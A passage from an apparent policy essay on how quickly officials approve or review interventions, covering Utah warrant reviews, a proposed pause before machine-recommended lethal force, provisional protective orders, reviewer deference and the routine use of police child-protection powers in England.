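Quick approval may involve little checking. Police officers in Utah apply for search warrants electronically, without having to appear before a judge in person (Pearl, *On Warrants & Waiting*, 2023). Researchers who examined the system's records found that the median review took three minutes, and that judges opened and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. Judges approved 93 percent of warrants on the first submission and 98 percent in the end (UConn Today, *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, 2026). Members of the state's judiciary dispute the study's conclusions (KSL NewsRadio, 2026).

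Officers may apply only when they have good evidence, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that the judges were careless. The three-minute median is more worrying, though some applications are short and simple. About 5 percent of applications passed only after the judge had sent them back, so judges did find faults in some.

When a review takes three minutes, delay does almost no harm in most cases, so the reviewer's accuracy is what matters. If 90 percent of applications are warranted and the two errors are equally bad, the review is worthwhile only if the share of unwarranted applications it blocks is more than nine times the share of warranted ones it blocks. A judge who approves nearly everything unread would do little harm by this measure, but would also provide little protection.

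### Fitting the pause to the time available

Some decisions can't wait three minutes. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes a minimum pause of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The pause would apply by default to attacks on people and on targets such as ships and aircraft. It would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, some of which have only milliseconds to react. Commanders could waive the pause when they had to, or require a longer one where there were many civilians.

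Viteznik bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. For the upper limit, Viteznik cites combat research in which people identified targets less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late.

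The evidence is better for the lower limit than for the upper one. Late position data can mislead people because the target has moved, but a pause needn't mislead them if the data stay fresh. Driving is also an imperfect comparison, because a driver can look at the road, whereas a naval officer may need to work out whether a radio signal comes from the ship in a satellite image. Five seconds might be enough to notice that something is odd but not to check it.

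During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft less than ten seconds after detecting it. Viteznik uses the case to show how little an operator can do in that time, and accepts that a five-second rule might not have prevented the shooting. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. An exception for projectiles could therefore have removed the pause in this case, because such an exception relies on the machine's own classification, which was wrong.

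Pausing is also risky, because an enemy whose weapons fire without a pause may strike first. But it makes sense to adjust the length of the wait to the danger, and doing so worked for implanted defibrillators.

### Taking a smaller step first

Officials can sometimes protect a person without the full intervention. The Children Act lets police stop anyone from taking a child out of hospital, which may be enough if the child is safe there. Since 2014, police throughout England and Wales have also been able to use emergency barring notices in domestic abuse cases, as *Domestic abuse orders* describes. If a notice requires a suspected abuser to leave, the rest of the family can stay at home.

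Massachusetts has a similar measure for people who may be dangerous with a gun. A judge can order the person's guns removed immediately without detaining the person, but a hearing must follow within 10 days for the order to continue. The Dorchester Reporter's *Rarely used 'red flag' law called useful tool to police gun holders* describes a review of 25 petitions from the law's first year and a half. Judges issued orders lasting at least a year in 16 of those cases.

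Smaller steps are especially useful when it is unclear whether action is warranted. Suppose a smaller step does a fifth of the harm of full action when action is unwarranted, and prevents 60 percent of the harm of waiting when action is warranted. If the two errors are equally bad, the smaller step is the best choice when the chance that action is warranted is between 25 and 67 percent. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it, to take full action.

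However, a smaller step is worth having only if the share of the harm of waiting that it prevents is larger than the share of the harm of acting that it causes. In the example, if people disobeyed the order so often that it prevented only 20 percent of the harm, it would not be the best choice at any probability. This is a real danger with protection orders. In a survey by the Law Commission of Ontario (2026), professionals described breaches as extremely common and enforcement as limited. Almost half also said courts rarely or never tailor the conditions to the case.

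### When a provisional step becomes permanent

Provisional action limits the harm of a mistake only if someone is willing to reverse the action. A judge may find it safer to leave a removed child in care, since people will blame the judge if the child goes home and is hurt. A baby may also become attached to a foster parent in the meantime, which then becomes a reason against sending the baby home, even if the removal was wrong.

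Reviewers' reluctance to reverse an action already taken can cancel the benefit of acting early. In the example of provisional removal, suppose there is a 1 percent chance of harm during the approval window, and count a lasting wrongful removal as one unit of harm. Then 100 cases produce 9.4 units under prior approval and 8.6 under provisional action. If reviewers become half as likely to reverse a removal once it has happened, whether or not it was warranted, provisional action produces 9.3 units and loses nearly all of its advantage.

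There is little direct evidence of how often reviewers defer in this way. *Emergency powers for child protection* (Masson, 2006) found that care proceedings followed emergency protection orders in England. Courts may have been reluctant to undo the first step, but many of the children may have needed to stay in care, because social workers used these orders in serious cases they already knew well, when parents refused to cooperate.

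The same two explanations could account for the disability figures. Nearly 90 percent of claims with early payments succeeded, as you would expect if the early findings were accurate. But the state offices make most of the early findings as well as the final medical decisions, and an examiner may approve a claim to avoid contradicting a colleague or stopping someone's income.

Reviewers may let an action continue because the evidence supports it or because someone has already acted. To tell which, an agency would need to record the evidence at the start and at each review, the reviewer's reasons, and whether the action continued. Repeated extensions without new evidence would be a warning sign of deference. A better test would be to give some of the same files to a second group of reviewers without telling them that anyone had already acted. If the second group approved fewer of the actions,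 the first group was probably deferring to the earlier decision. Social Security could run this test by hiding the early payments from a random selection of examiners.

### When the emergency exception becomes routine

Emergency powers let officials act without asking for approval, which tempts them to use the powers even when there is time to ask. The Family Rights Group, a British charity, says that social workers should ask the police to use their emergency power only if there is no other option. Yet the Centre for Justice Innovation estimates in a briefing that police in England and Wales used this child protection power about 12,000 times in 2024. The rate varied 34-fold between forces, from 0.75 to 25.6 uses per 10,000 children.

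Police and child protection specialists told the centre that officers sometimes use their protective powers unnecessarily. They suggested causes including poor training, fear of the consequences of not acting, and a lack of children's services staff to consult at night. Differences in how much danger children face are unlikely to explain all the variation in rates between forces. But the figures don't show which forces are making mistakes, and those with the lowest rates may be leaving children in danger. *National Child Protection Inspections* (2019), by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, however, found that officers were good at using these powers when necessary.

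Some police forces try to limit the power by requiring a discussion first. Dorset Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2025) explains that officers must discuss less intrusive options with an inspector and with children's social care, unless there are exceptional reasons not to. This may prevent some needless removals, but it brings back a short wait for approval, and officers could come to overuse the "exceptional reasons" too.

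Dorset Police counted 72 uses of the power in 2024, involving 81 children, including four who were involved twice. It doesn't record how long each child stayed in police protection, so we can't tell from its figures whether officers kept to the 72-hour limit. People who sent the same questions to North Yorkshire Police offered to drop all except the one asking how many times it had used the power, because other forces had told them the rest might take too much manual work to answer.

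Better records needn't mean more paperwork. Utah's warrant system automatically logs when an officer submits an application, when the judge opens it and decides, and when the officer serves the warrant. For emergency removals, agencies would also need to record when the worker first thought the child was in danger, whether a judge was available then, and what happened to the child afterwards. If most emergency removals took place while a judge was available, workers would probably be using the emergency exception routinely. If most took place at night and at weekends, the more likely problem would be that workers couldn't reach a judge, as in New York City when the court was closed. An on-call approver could then prevent many of these removals.
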